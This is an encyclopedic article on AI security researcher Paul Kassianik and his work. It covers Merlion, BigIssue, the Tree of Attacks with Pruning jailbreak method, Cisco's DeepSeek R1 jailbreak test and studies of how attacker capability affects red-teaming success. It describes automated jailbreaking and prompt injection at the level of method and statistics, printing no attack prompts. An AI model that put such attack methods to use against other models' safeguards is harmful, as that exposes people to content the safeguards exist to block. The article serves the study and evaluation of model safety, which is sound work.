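# Paul Kassianik: career and research in AI security

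## Education, Salesforce and the path to Cisco

Paul Kassianik is an AI safety and security researcher. Most of his published work since 2023 concerns language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer written requests with text. Kassianik worked at the business software company Salesforce and then at the start-up Robust Intelligence, and joined the networking company Cisco when it bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. He is a co-author of Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method in which one language model attacks another. At Cisco he published on a safety test of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and he is first author of the report on Foundation-Sec-8B, a language model for security analysts.

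The work matters because companies now put language models into products that anyone can talk to. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a determined user can often find wording that gets round the training. To learn how often this happens, a company has to try many attacks before its customers do, which is slow by hand. Language models can also help defenders, for instance by summarising security alerts, and Kassianik has worked on defensive uses too.

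Several terms recur below. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others exploit them. In automated red-teaming, software (often another language model) writes and improves the attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content its developers trained it to refuse. A guardrail is a safeguard, inside a model or added around it, meant to block harmful requests or answers.

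The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. It depends on how many tries the attacker had and on who or what judged the answers, so rates from different tests may not be comparable. HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours, removes one source of difference by giving researchers the same requests. Developers also use it to test their own models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), including Kassianik, used it for the safety test of a later Foundation-Sec model in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*.

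### Berkeley and Salesforce

Cisco's author page *Paul Kassianik* lists a B.A. in applied mathematics, with a focus in computer science, from the University of California, Berkeley. It also lists a research engineer role at Salesforce, where Kassianik worked on language models that generate code and on industrial time-series analysis. The page gives no graduation year and no dates for Salesforce or Cisco, so dates have to come from Kassianik's publications, which the computer science bibliography dblp lists from 2021 onwards in its entry *Paul Kassianik*.

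The first is Merlion, Salesforce's open-source Python library for time series. A time series is a set of measurements in order of time, such as a server's memory use every ten seconds or a shop's daily takings. Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues (2021) described the library in *Merlion*, a report with 23 authors from four Salesforce teams. Kassianik is listed second and belonged to the AI research team. He and his colleagues complained that engineers could not easily find out which model suited a job, because each existing tool had its own interface, and academic papers and companies measured success in different ways.

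One of Merlion's two main tasks is forecasting, or predicting the next values in a series. Bhatnagar and colleagues mostly scored forecasts with a percentage error, which divides each miss by the average of the true and predicted values. On 414 hourly series from M4, a public forecasting competition, a classic statistical method called ARIMA had a mean error of 33.5%. When Merlion first searched each series for a repeating cycle and tuned the method to it, the error fell to 13.6%. On M4's daily series, the same step made no real difference (3.2% before, 3.3% after). Bhatnagar and colleagues explain such results by saying that many of the datasets have no well-defined cycle.

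The other task is anomaly detection, which means picking out values that depart from normal behaviour. One of Merlion's simplest detectors, WindStats, cuts the week into windows of, say, six hours and compares each new value with the history of the same window. The anomaly score is

s = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the new value, μ the historical average for that window and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how much values usually vary. Suppose a web service has received on average 1,000 requests a minute on Monday afternoons, with a standard deviation of 50. A reading of 1,200 then scores (1,200 − 1,000) / 50 = 4, which is unusual. If the Sunday night average is 300 and the standard deviation 30, the same reading on a Sunday night scores 30. Bhatnagar and colleagues themselves mention that an abnormal number of requests can be the sign of an attack, which is about as close as the Salesforce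 papers come to Kassianik's later field.

Other detectors score on different scales, so Merlion converts every score into a common unit based on how rare a score of that size is. A score larger than 95% of earlier ones becomes roughly 2, and one larger than 99.7% becomes roughly 3. The library can then average the scores from several detectors. It can also wait for two high scores close together before raising an alarm, and suppress repeats for a couple of hours, because people stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms.

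In practice, companies retrain such models every day or every week as new data come in, and Merlion simulates this too. Its evaluator trains a model on an early stretch of the data, lets it predict up to the next retraining date, retrains it on the data up to that date, and repeats this to the end of the series. It then compares the predictions with what happened. The retraining schedule mattered only for some methods. Bhatnagar and colleagues scored detectors by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of anomalies caught. Daily retraining raised ARIMA's F1 by 0.162 on average and hourly retraining by 0.227, while Isolation Forest, which uses decision trees, gained 0.006 from daily retraining, well within chance.

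Averaging three detectors gave the best results on two of the four data collections and the second best on the other two. Its F1 was on average 0.034 below that of the best method for each collection. The next smallest average gap was 0.129, for a simple baseline that compares each value with earlier ones. All the methods' scores are somewhat inflated, because Bhatnagar and colleagues reported each method's best result across retraining schedules and, for one collection, used the test data to set the alarm threshold. They did not present the experiments as an attempt at record results.

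Two years later, Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues (2023) published a six-page version of the *Merlion* paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, with the new subtitle *End-to-End Machine Learning for Time Series*. By then the library also had a visual dashboard that needs no programming, and it could spread large jobs over many machines.

Kassianik's code work is harder to trace. Cisco's biography mentions code generation, but dblp lists no paper by him on a code-generating model. The only named code project is *BigIssue*, a benchmark (a standard test) for finding bugs, which Kassianik, Pang and colleagues posted in July 2022. Kassianik is first author, with a note that he and Erik Nijkamp contributed equally.

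BigIssue addressed a weakness in automatic program repair, where software tries to fix faulty code without human help. The best system at the time could fix 67 of the 357 bugs in a widely used test set. Kassianik and colleagues blamed this partly on training models to fix bugs that someone else had already located. They also pointed to short context, since a popular code model could read 512 tokens (word fragments) at once, while an average Java file had about 7,500.

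They built two sets of test cases. For each artificial case, they removed a passage of 64 to 128 tokens from a real Java file and had InCoder, an existing code-generating model, fill the gap. The task was to identify the lines InCoder rewrote. For the realistic set, they took closed bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub whose fix changed only one Java file, apart from test code. This gave 10,905 bugs from 4,233 projects. A line counted as buggy if the fix changed or deleted it.

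The team knew that this rule was crude. They checked 100 of the reports by hand and found that 84 were valid bugs. If the rate is the same throughout, about 1,700 of the 10,905 are not valid. Kassianik and colleagues chose quantity over hand-picked quality because earlier collections were small or narrow. Their experiments suggested that a model can do well on artificial bugs, even sophisticated ones, and still do poorly on real ones.

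### Robust Intelligence

Cisco's biography leaves out Kassianik's employer between Salesforce and Cisco. *Tree of Attacks*, posted in December 2023, lists Kassianik's affiliation as Robust Intelligence. Cisco's author page includes a post on that method among Kassianik's articles, and Cisco's page about Robust Intelligence presents the same work as the start-up's research. Since *BigIssue* still lists a Salesforce address, Kassianik most likely moved between July 2022 and December 2023.

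Academics at Harvard founded Robust Intelligence in 2019, according to its investor Sequoia Capital. Yaron Singer, a Harvard professor of computer science and applied mathematics, started it with Kojin Oshiba and was its chief executive until 2024. Constellation Research's *Yaron Singer* lists JP Morgan Chase, PayPal and Apple among the large companies that used its products and frameworks.

Robust Intelligence sold protection for AI models from development through to daily use. Its testing, which it called algorithmic red teaming, used software to attack a customer's model and report where it failed. It also sold AI Firewall, a guardrail added around a model. Mitchell (2024), in *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*, described the product as a firewall for applications that use AI, and connected Cisco's interest to customers who had stalled their own AI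 projects over security worries. The threats the company listed included jailbreaks, prompt injection (planting text in the material a model reads, in order to divert it) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).

A new attack method discovered by researchers at such a firm could become a new test for customers. The company also studied how to extract training data from chatbots, and Kassianik co-wrote a September 2024 paper on the subject, *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition*.

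### The acquisition and the Cisco years

Cisco's investment arm had put money into Robust Intelligence a couple of years before Cisco bought the start-up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). The price of the acquisition is not public.

Cisco's list of acquisitions dates the announcement of the Robust Intelligence purchase to 26 August 2024. Cisco updated the announcement, *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), on 24 September 2024 to say that the purchase was complete. A later Cisco page about Robust Intelligence gives the date of the purchase as October 2024. The September date is the better one because Cisco recorded it at the time, and a company does not normally report a purchase as complete before it closes.

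Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with a central part in two later projects: AI Defense, a product line for protecting customers' AI systems that continues the start-up's business, and Foundation AI, a research team that makes AI models for cybersecurity. Amin Karbasi, who leads Foundation AI, was chief scientist at Robust Intelligence, according to Cisco's *Amin Karbasi*. Singer became a vice president of engineering for AI at Cisco. Karbasi, Singer and Oshiba all appear with Kassianik on the Foundation AI model reports, so the acquisition brought a working group to Cisco more or less intact.

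Kassianik published more after the move. Five of the nine distinct works that dblp listed in September 2025 are from that year. They include a paper on automated attacks, a study of how attack success depends on the abilities of attacker and target, and two Foundation-Sec reports. Most of the nine have several authors, and Kassianik is listed first on only two, *BigIssue* and the first Foundation-Sec report.

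Cisco's undated biography of Kassianik gives his title as AI Safety and Security Researcher in the Security Business Group. His profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is also undated and lists Cisco and Cisco Foundation AI as his organisations. The report by Yang and colleagues places him at Foundation AI in January 2026. The latest dated evidence is from 12 February 2026, when Cisco announced that a Foundation-Sec model would write alert summaries in Splunk, its software for security teams. In the post, Cisco thanks him for contributing to the project, and his author page lists the post among his articles.

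It is uncertain whether he still held the post in December 2026. In August 2026 Foundation AI published *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026), a report on small models that search a code repository for the files containing a known type of security flaw, a task similar to the one in *BigIssue*. Kassianik is not among its eleven authors. That is weak evidence that he had left, since he may have been working on another of the team's projects.

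## Testing language models automatically, from GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Kassianik's first published work on automated red-teaming was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in December 2023. He is third of the paper's seven authors, who came from Robust Intelligence and Yale University. TAP automates a human red-teamer's trial and error. One language model writes and revises prompts until the model under test gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reported success on 90% of harmful requests against OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with 60% for the best earlier method.

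The team wanted a method that needed no human supervision and no knowledge of a model's inner workings. They argued that an automated attack is a bigger problem for developers than a manual one because anyone can run it on a large scale. An attack that only sends prompts and reads the answers also shows that keeping a model's design secret does not protect it.

### The DeepSeek R1 test

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, in January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, for a reported training cost of about $6 million. Most coverage focused on performance and cost, but six researchers from Cisco's newly acquired Robust Intelligence team and the University of Pennsylvania examined the model's safety: Kassianik, Yaron Singer, Amin Karbasi, Mahdi Sabbaghi, Hamed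 Hassani and George Pappas. Cisco published their results on its blog on 31 January 2025, without saying who did which part.

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated attack on each. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people reviewed the jailbreaks. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

They ran the models at temperature 0. A language model gives every possible next word fragment a probability, and the temperature sets how much chance affects which one it picks. At 0 the model always picks the most probable fragment, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. Cisco called this the most conservative setting. It makes results easier to reproduce but removes the benefit of asking again. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two older Llama models and found that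 the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. A persistent user of an ordinary chatbot might therefore get further than a test at temperature 0 suggests.

The team tested five other models for comparison. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists them, and the table gives their rates from Cisco's chart. The intervals are calculated from the number of successes.

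| Model | Developer | Successes out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

A 95% interval allows for the luck of the draw. If the researchers repeated the test many times with fresh random requests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The usual formula is

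p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of requests. For R1, p is 1, so the term under the root is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if 50 requests had proved that R1 never refuses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against the formula for small tests for this reason among others. An exact method asks instead how low the true rate could be before 50 successes in a row became too unlikely, with the limit set at 2.5%. That means solving θ⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives θ = 0.929, or about 93%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a method called the Wilson interval, because exact intervals tend to be too wide, but for R1 the two agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

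R1 was clearly weaker than o1-preview in this test, since their intervals are more than 50 points apart. The test does not establish whether R1 was weaker than Llama, because Llama resisted only two requests that R1 did not. If the two models were equally weak, each of those requests would have been equally likely to favour either model, and both would favour Llama one time in four. GPT-4o resisted seven requests that R1 did not. If those two models were equally weak, all seven would favour GPT-4o only one time in 128, so R1 probably was weaker than GPT-4o under this attack. Both calculations assume that all the models faced the same 50 requests, as Cisco's description suggests.

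A larger sample could have shown whether R1 resists fewer harmful requests than Llama. At the same rates, Llama would have resisted about 16 of HarmBench's 400 requests and R1 none, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Based on the cost Cisco reported, testing the full set would have cost at most $400.

### What the rates depend on

On 4 February 2025 the same six researchers published *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), in which they reported a 56% success rate on o1-preview with a different attack setting. In that setting R1's rate was again 100%, and the rates for Llama, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude also match those in Cisco's chart. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is thus 44 points in the paper, compared with 74 in the blog post. Chance still does not explain the smaller gap, as the interval for 28 successes out of 50 is 41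 to 70%, but o1-preview looks much less safe than the blog post suggested.

Other models' rates varied too. Sabbaghi and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4o for between 28% and 94% of the requests, depending on the attack. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and Kassianik later helped to study how the attacker's capability affects it.

The number of tries per request can greatly affect an attack's measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft discuss a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first had 392 chances at each request, while the second had a single answer judged. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Cisco did not state in its post how many tries each request got, but the models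 in its test can still be compared with one another if they all got the same number.

A judge may also miss some harmful answers and wrongly flag some harmless ones, at different rates for different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each fail half the time and a judge that grades 80% of each model's answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Human review, as in the R1 test, should remove many wrongly flagged answers, but it does not establish whether the remaining answers were useful. Cisco reported that R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every request, and a reader asked in the comments whether those answers were correct.

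Cisco later tested 15 closed models for its report *Proprietary Problems*. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time when the attacker had a single message and 24.68% of the time when the attack ran over a conversation. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than in single messages.

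### Cheap training as an explanation

In the most disputed sentence of its blog post, Cisco wrote that DeepSeek's "claimed cost-efficient training methods" may have compromised R1's safety mechanisms. Cisco named three methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results; chain-of-thought, the step-by-step working of a reasoning model; and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated the claim in their paper.

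To test this claim, the researchers would have needed two versions of a model that had the same safety training and differed only in these methods. Instead, they compared R1 with five models from other companies, which differ from it in data, size, budget and safety work. The results do not fit the claim very well either. Llama, which is not a reasoning model, did about as badly as R1, and o1-preview, the only other reasoning model in the test, did best. Distillation is an odd explanation because, by Cisco's account, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models out of the large one. It could explain R1's result only if the team had tested one of the small versions. Cisco did not give the size of the model it tested, and a reader asked about that too.

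Readers raised the main objection at the time. One asked Cisco how confident it was in the claim and called the word "compromised" a bit inflammatory, since DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into safety in the first place. Another pointed out there was no evidence against building guardrails into later reasoning models. Others thought that having few restrictions was an advantage in a model that developers build into their own products.

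If the training method damaged the model's safety, other companies that copy the method will have the same problem, whereas a developer can fix a lack of safety training. DJ Sampath, then a vice president of product at Cisco, leaned towards a lack of safety training as the explanation when he spoke to WIRED. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes him as calling the result a trade-off and saying that the investment had perhaps not gone into thinking about safety and security.

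Later studies made fairer comparisons, and they give the claim some support. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the same company's model without the reasoning training. It calls this weakness unsurprising because R1 had no extensive safety training. According to *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), R1 models gave more help with malicious requests than their non-reasoning counterparts, and a distilled version was less safe than the original model in every test. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models became less safe after training on examples of reasoning that included no safety examples.

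These findings suggest that reasoning training can weaken a model's safety if the developer does nothing to preserve it. They do not show that reasoning itself is the cause. *Proprietary Problems* found the opposite pattern in one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, where the success rate of conversational attacks was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on. None of this work isolates the effect of low cost either. The blog post's "may have" was fair as a hypothesis, but the test could not confirm it.

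DeepSeek's weakness seems to have lasted. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI reported that one publicly known attack succeeded every time against the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Guardrails and the case for testing

Cisco's post also recommends that companies use third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells as part of AI Defense. AI Defense also includes automated testing that uses a method similar to the study's. The team did not test R1 with an added guardrail, so the study does not show how much one would help.

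The group's papers give mixed evidence on whether filters stop these attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues found that TAP kept a high success rate against models protected by Llama Guard, a widely used filter, but Sabbaghi and colleagues succeeded on only 2% of requests against Cygnet, a model with a strict safety filter. A good filter can evidently stop most of these attacks, but a company cannot assume that the filter it buys will do so.

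Outer filters also complicate comparisons between models. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), another early study, R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, but a safeguard rejected 44.8% of the inputs meant for o3-mini, apparently before they reached the model. Part of the difference therefore comes from OpenAI's service rather than its model. Cisco attributed o1's resistance to "model guardrails" without distinguishing the model from the service.

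The researchers' case for testing is stronger than their case about training. They argued that everyone was talking about R1's performance and hardly anyone about its security, and that rigorous evaluation should ensure that gains in efficiency and reasoning do not make models less safe. The test's low price supports their argument, because a company that plans to build on a new model can afford to check it first instead of relying on the developer's assessment. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with GPT-4o, and much better when combined with DeepSeek's risk control system. A company that runs R1 on its own computers would have to provide such a system itself.

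### Press coverage

Most headlines were about R1's 100% attack success rate. In the Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) compared R1 only with o1-preview, which had the lowest rate of the models tested. He also described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, but the 50 items were harmful requests, and the software generated the attacks.

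Other outlets ran equally stark headlines but reported more of the results. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, in Futurism, said that Llama had done almost as badly, and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an F in Safety From Researchers* also gave Llama's 96%. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its Safety and Security* said that R1 was not considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o, a claim the statistics support for Llama.

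Some press coverage got details wrong. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported that Cisco's researchers argued a smaller training budget had affected the model's safety, when they had said only that it "may have".

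### Cisco's automated testing in November 2026

By November 2026 AI Defense had about 400 to 500 customers, according to Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*. The product offers two kinds of automated red-teaming. The standard kind takes minutes and tests for weaknesses that almost any AI application might have, such as jailbreaks and leaks of sensitive data. For the adaptive kind, customers describe their concerns in plain language, and the software studies the target, writes attacks to match and changes its approach based on the target's answers. Many targets are now agents, AI systems that can use tools and act on other systems, so a successful attack can do more than produce harmful text.

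On 9 November, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that Claude Mythos, one of the most capable models available, would strengthen the adaptive tests. Customers will not be able to use Mythos directly. They choose the target and the objective, and Cisco's software runs the attack. Cisco allows tests only on systems that the customer has permission to test, ties each test to a named operator and keeps records for audit. At the time, the Mythos tests were still "coming soon" for selected large companies, and Cisco had not set a date for wider release.

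## How attack success depends on the capability of attacker and target

Cisco's R1 test compared six models under one kind of attack. In a later study, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) also varied the attacker. They asked what happens to red-teaming when the model under test is more capable than the tester, which they call a weak-to-strong problem. An attack may fail because the model has good safeguards or because the tester was not capable enough. If models keep improving and testers do not, a company can conclude less and less from a test that finds no problems.

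Kassianik, who was affiliated with Cisco's Foundation AI, is the second of the paper's four authors, alongside Alexander Panfilov, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping. They posted the first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, in May 2025, with more than 500 pairs of attacker and target. The February 2026 revision, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, has more than 600 pairs. It changes "laws" to "trends" in the title and "jailbreaking scaling law" to "jailbreaking scaling curve" in the abstract. The new wording is more accurate, because some models do not fit the pattern.

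### How the study worked

The team used 22 language models as attackers and 29 as targets, for 638 possible pairs. The attacks imitated human red-teamers, much as Tree of Attacks with Pruning does. The team tested every target on the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, whereas the R1 researchers had drawn 50 at random. Using the same requests throughout makes the pairs comparable, though the first 50 may not be typical of all 400.

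As in the R1 test, 50 requests give only a rough result for any one pair. The results are more reliable across all 638 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because they share models and requests. Any conclusion about what makes a good attacker is based on just 22 models.

Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, as a stand-in for general ability. The exam has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, including physics, law and psychology, and most questions offer ten possible answers. A model's score is the fraction of questions it answers correctly. The exam contains no attacks and does not test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

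### From exam scores to a curve

Exam scores and attack success rates both lie between 0 and 1. A straight line fitted to such numbers will sooner or later predict a rate above 100% or below zero. The usual remedy is the logit transform:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. A success rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and a rate of 10% has a logit of about −2.2. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can run along it without leaving the possible range. (Rates of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite logits and need a small adjustment first.)

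The capability gap is the difference between the two models' exam scores after the same transform:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

It is positive when the attacker has the higher score, zero when the two are level and negative when the target is ahead. For a given target, the model is then a straight line:

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

Here k is the slope, or how strongly success depends on the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are level. Turning the logit back into a percentage gives

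attack success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))

which is an S-shaped curve. It is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A fall of 1 on the logit scale takes a success rate of 50% down to 27%, but it takes 90% down only to 77%, and 10% down to 4%. An attacker who is far ahead of the target therefore loses little when the target improves slightly. Around the middle of the curve, the same improvement costs the attacker much more.

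Panfilov and colleagues also placed people on this scale by assuming a human score of 0.898, which has a logit of log(0.898 / 0.102), or 2.18. Against a target that scores 0.60, with a logit of 0.41, the gap is 1.77 in the human's favour. Against one that scores 0.95, with a logit of 2.94, the gap is −0.77, so the human is behind.

How much this lowers the human's success rate depends on the slope, k. Assuming for simplicity that k is 1 and that b is the same for both targets, the odds of success are about 13 times lower against the stronger model. A red-teamer who succeeded on 90% of requests against the weaker target would succeed on about 42% against the stronger one.

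The human score of 0.898 cancels out of that comparison, so it doesn't affect how fast success falls as models improve. It does determine when models overtake people, which would happen earlier than forecast if the score is too high and later if it is too low.

The transform also magnifies small differences between high exam scores. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 has about the same effect as a rise from 0.60 to 0.72. Once the best models all score above 0.90, a few faulty questions could noticeably change the predicted success rate.

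### What the study found

More capable models were better attackers. Of the three findings, this one has the most direct practical use, because a company that tests its product with a weak attacker will tend to underestimate the risk from a strong one.

The second finding is that attack success dropped sharply once the target's capability exceeded the attacker's. The paper's curve is derived from this pattern and predicts how often attackers of different ability will succeed against a particular target.

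Attack success also correlated more strongly with scores in the social science parts of MMLU-Pro than with scores in science and mathematics. That makes some sense if jailbreaking resembles persuasion, but a model that answers psychology exam questions correctly is not necessarily persuasive. Models that are good at one subject also tend to be good at the others, so it is hard to separate the subjects with only 22 attackers. The result is a good reason to measure persuasion directly, which the study did not do.

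### The authors' advice

Panfilov, Kassianik and their colleagues concluded, among other things, that developers should retest systems already in use against newer attacker models. A deployed model stays as capable as it was at release, while the models that anyone can download and use as attackers keep getting better. The capability gap therefore shifts in the attacker's favour, and safety tests from launch day go out of date.

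Retesting helps most when the developer can still make changes, such as adding a filter to a model it runs itself or retraining that model. A developer cannot fix copies of an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) that other people already have.

The paper also recommends that developers measure and control how well their models persuade and manipulate. Safety evaluations often concentrate on dangerous knowledge, such as chemistry or hacking. If the finding about social science holds up, a model with no unusual scientific knowledge could still be a dangerous attacker because it is good at persuading other models.

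They wrote that real-world harm from jailbreaks had so far been limited. That is harder to say now, because AI Frontiers' 2026 article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in cyberattacks. This doesn't necessarily mean the harm is large.

### Will human red-teamers lose their effectiveness?

The paper forecasts that attackers of fixed capability, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. This forecast is tentative because the study tested no human attackers and used a benchmark score to represent them.

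The score is questionable. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced MMLU, the easier exam on which MMLU-Pro is based, gives the same figure, 89.8%, as an estimate of expert performance. Hardly anyone is an expert in every subject on the exam, so a typical red-teamer would score far lower. Yet people who would fail the physics questions can be very good at finding a chatbot's weak points. The study does not establish that a person and a language model with the same exam score are equally good attackers.

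A larger problem is that the curve describes how attack success against one target changes as attackers get stronger, while the forecast is about one attacker whose targets get stronger. The forecast follows from the curve only if new targets have roughly the same k and b as the old ones. But b depends partly on how much safety training a model has had, which varies widely between developers. Four early Llama models already break the trend, so models with similar exam scores can differ a good deal in how well they resist attack.

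The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has data closer to the forecast. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) kept the attacker fixed, using attacks from a public competition, and varied the capability of the targets. AISI measured capability with GPQA, an exam of difficult science questions, and found almost no link with robustness. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

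This does not refute the capability-gap study. The competition tested the security of AI agents, which is a different task from getting a chatbot to answer HarmBench requests, and the models came from companies with very different safety programmes. Those differences could hide a real effect of capability. But predicting whether human attackers will fail against the next model also requires predicting its defences, and the exam score predicts those poorly.

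Differences within a single model support the same conclusion. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported that the same system could take five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model is equally capable in both cases, so the extra time must come from the protection its developer added for biology.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) studied how model size and attackers' computing power affect robustness in classification tasks, in which a model sorts text into categories. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Larger models did need fewer examples to learn from adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, so capability may help a model learn a defence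 when its developer provides such training. Attackers still gained more from extra computing power than defenders did from this training, although Howe and colleagues thought that large, well-trained models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request put to it directly, but that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. This does not contradict the trend, since FAR.AI did not vary the attackers' capability or measure whether they were more capable than the model. Weak safety training is the better explanation, particularly because one of the successful attacks was already public and had worked on the previous version.

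That case also shows that the study's account of attackers is incomplete, because someone who copies a published jailbreak relies on the skill of the person who wrote it. A stronger model may resist most red-teamers but still be easy for anyone to break once one expert has succeeded and shared the jailbreak.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, makes a similar point about safety effort. The cost of reliably jailbreaking the models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran. For those two, FAR.AI found no attack that worked across many requests below an estimated $14,000. Differences in general ability among four leading models are unlikely to explain such a range. However, AI Frontiers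 reports that a jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Human testers since the study

The best evidence for the forecast is OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a language model the company trained to attack other models. In scenarios unlike those in its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These figures are for prompt injections, not jailbreaks.

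The result shows that a specialised machine can beat people by a wide margin. It is weaker evidence about the capability gap, because the humans and the machine attacked the same target. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red also did better than GPT-5.5, a strong general model that OpenAI had simply instructed to attack. Practice at attacking seems to give an advantage beyond general ability, and an exam score would not measure it.

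OpenAI's defensive results also fit the idea that training matters more than capability. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI reports that this training did not affect the model's normal capabilities. Some of the improvement may be specific to GPT-Red, so another attacker could succeed more often.

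Human experts can still jailbreak leading systems, but it takes them longer. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first for biological misuse took an expert ten minutes using a known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. By then, AISI had found a jailbreak for every system it had tested that worked across many harmful requests. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

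On another system, the same team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts. When red-teamers work this way, their tools improve along with the models they test, so the forecast's assumption of fixed capability does not hold. OpenAI plans to keep human and outside red-teaming alongside GPT-Red. The forecast is most plausible for a person who types attacks by hand against a well-defended model, but even then the defences probably matter more than the model's exam score.

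## Building security language models at Cisco's Foundation AI

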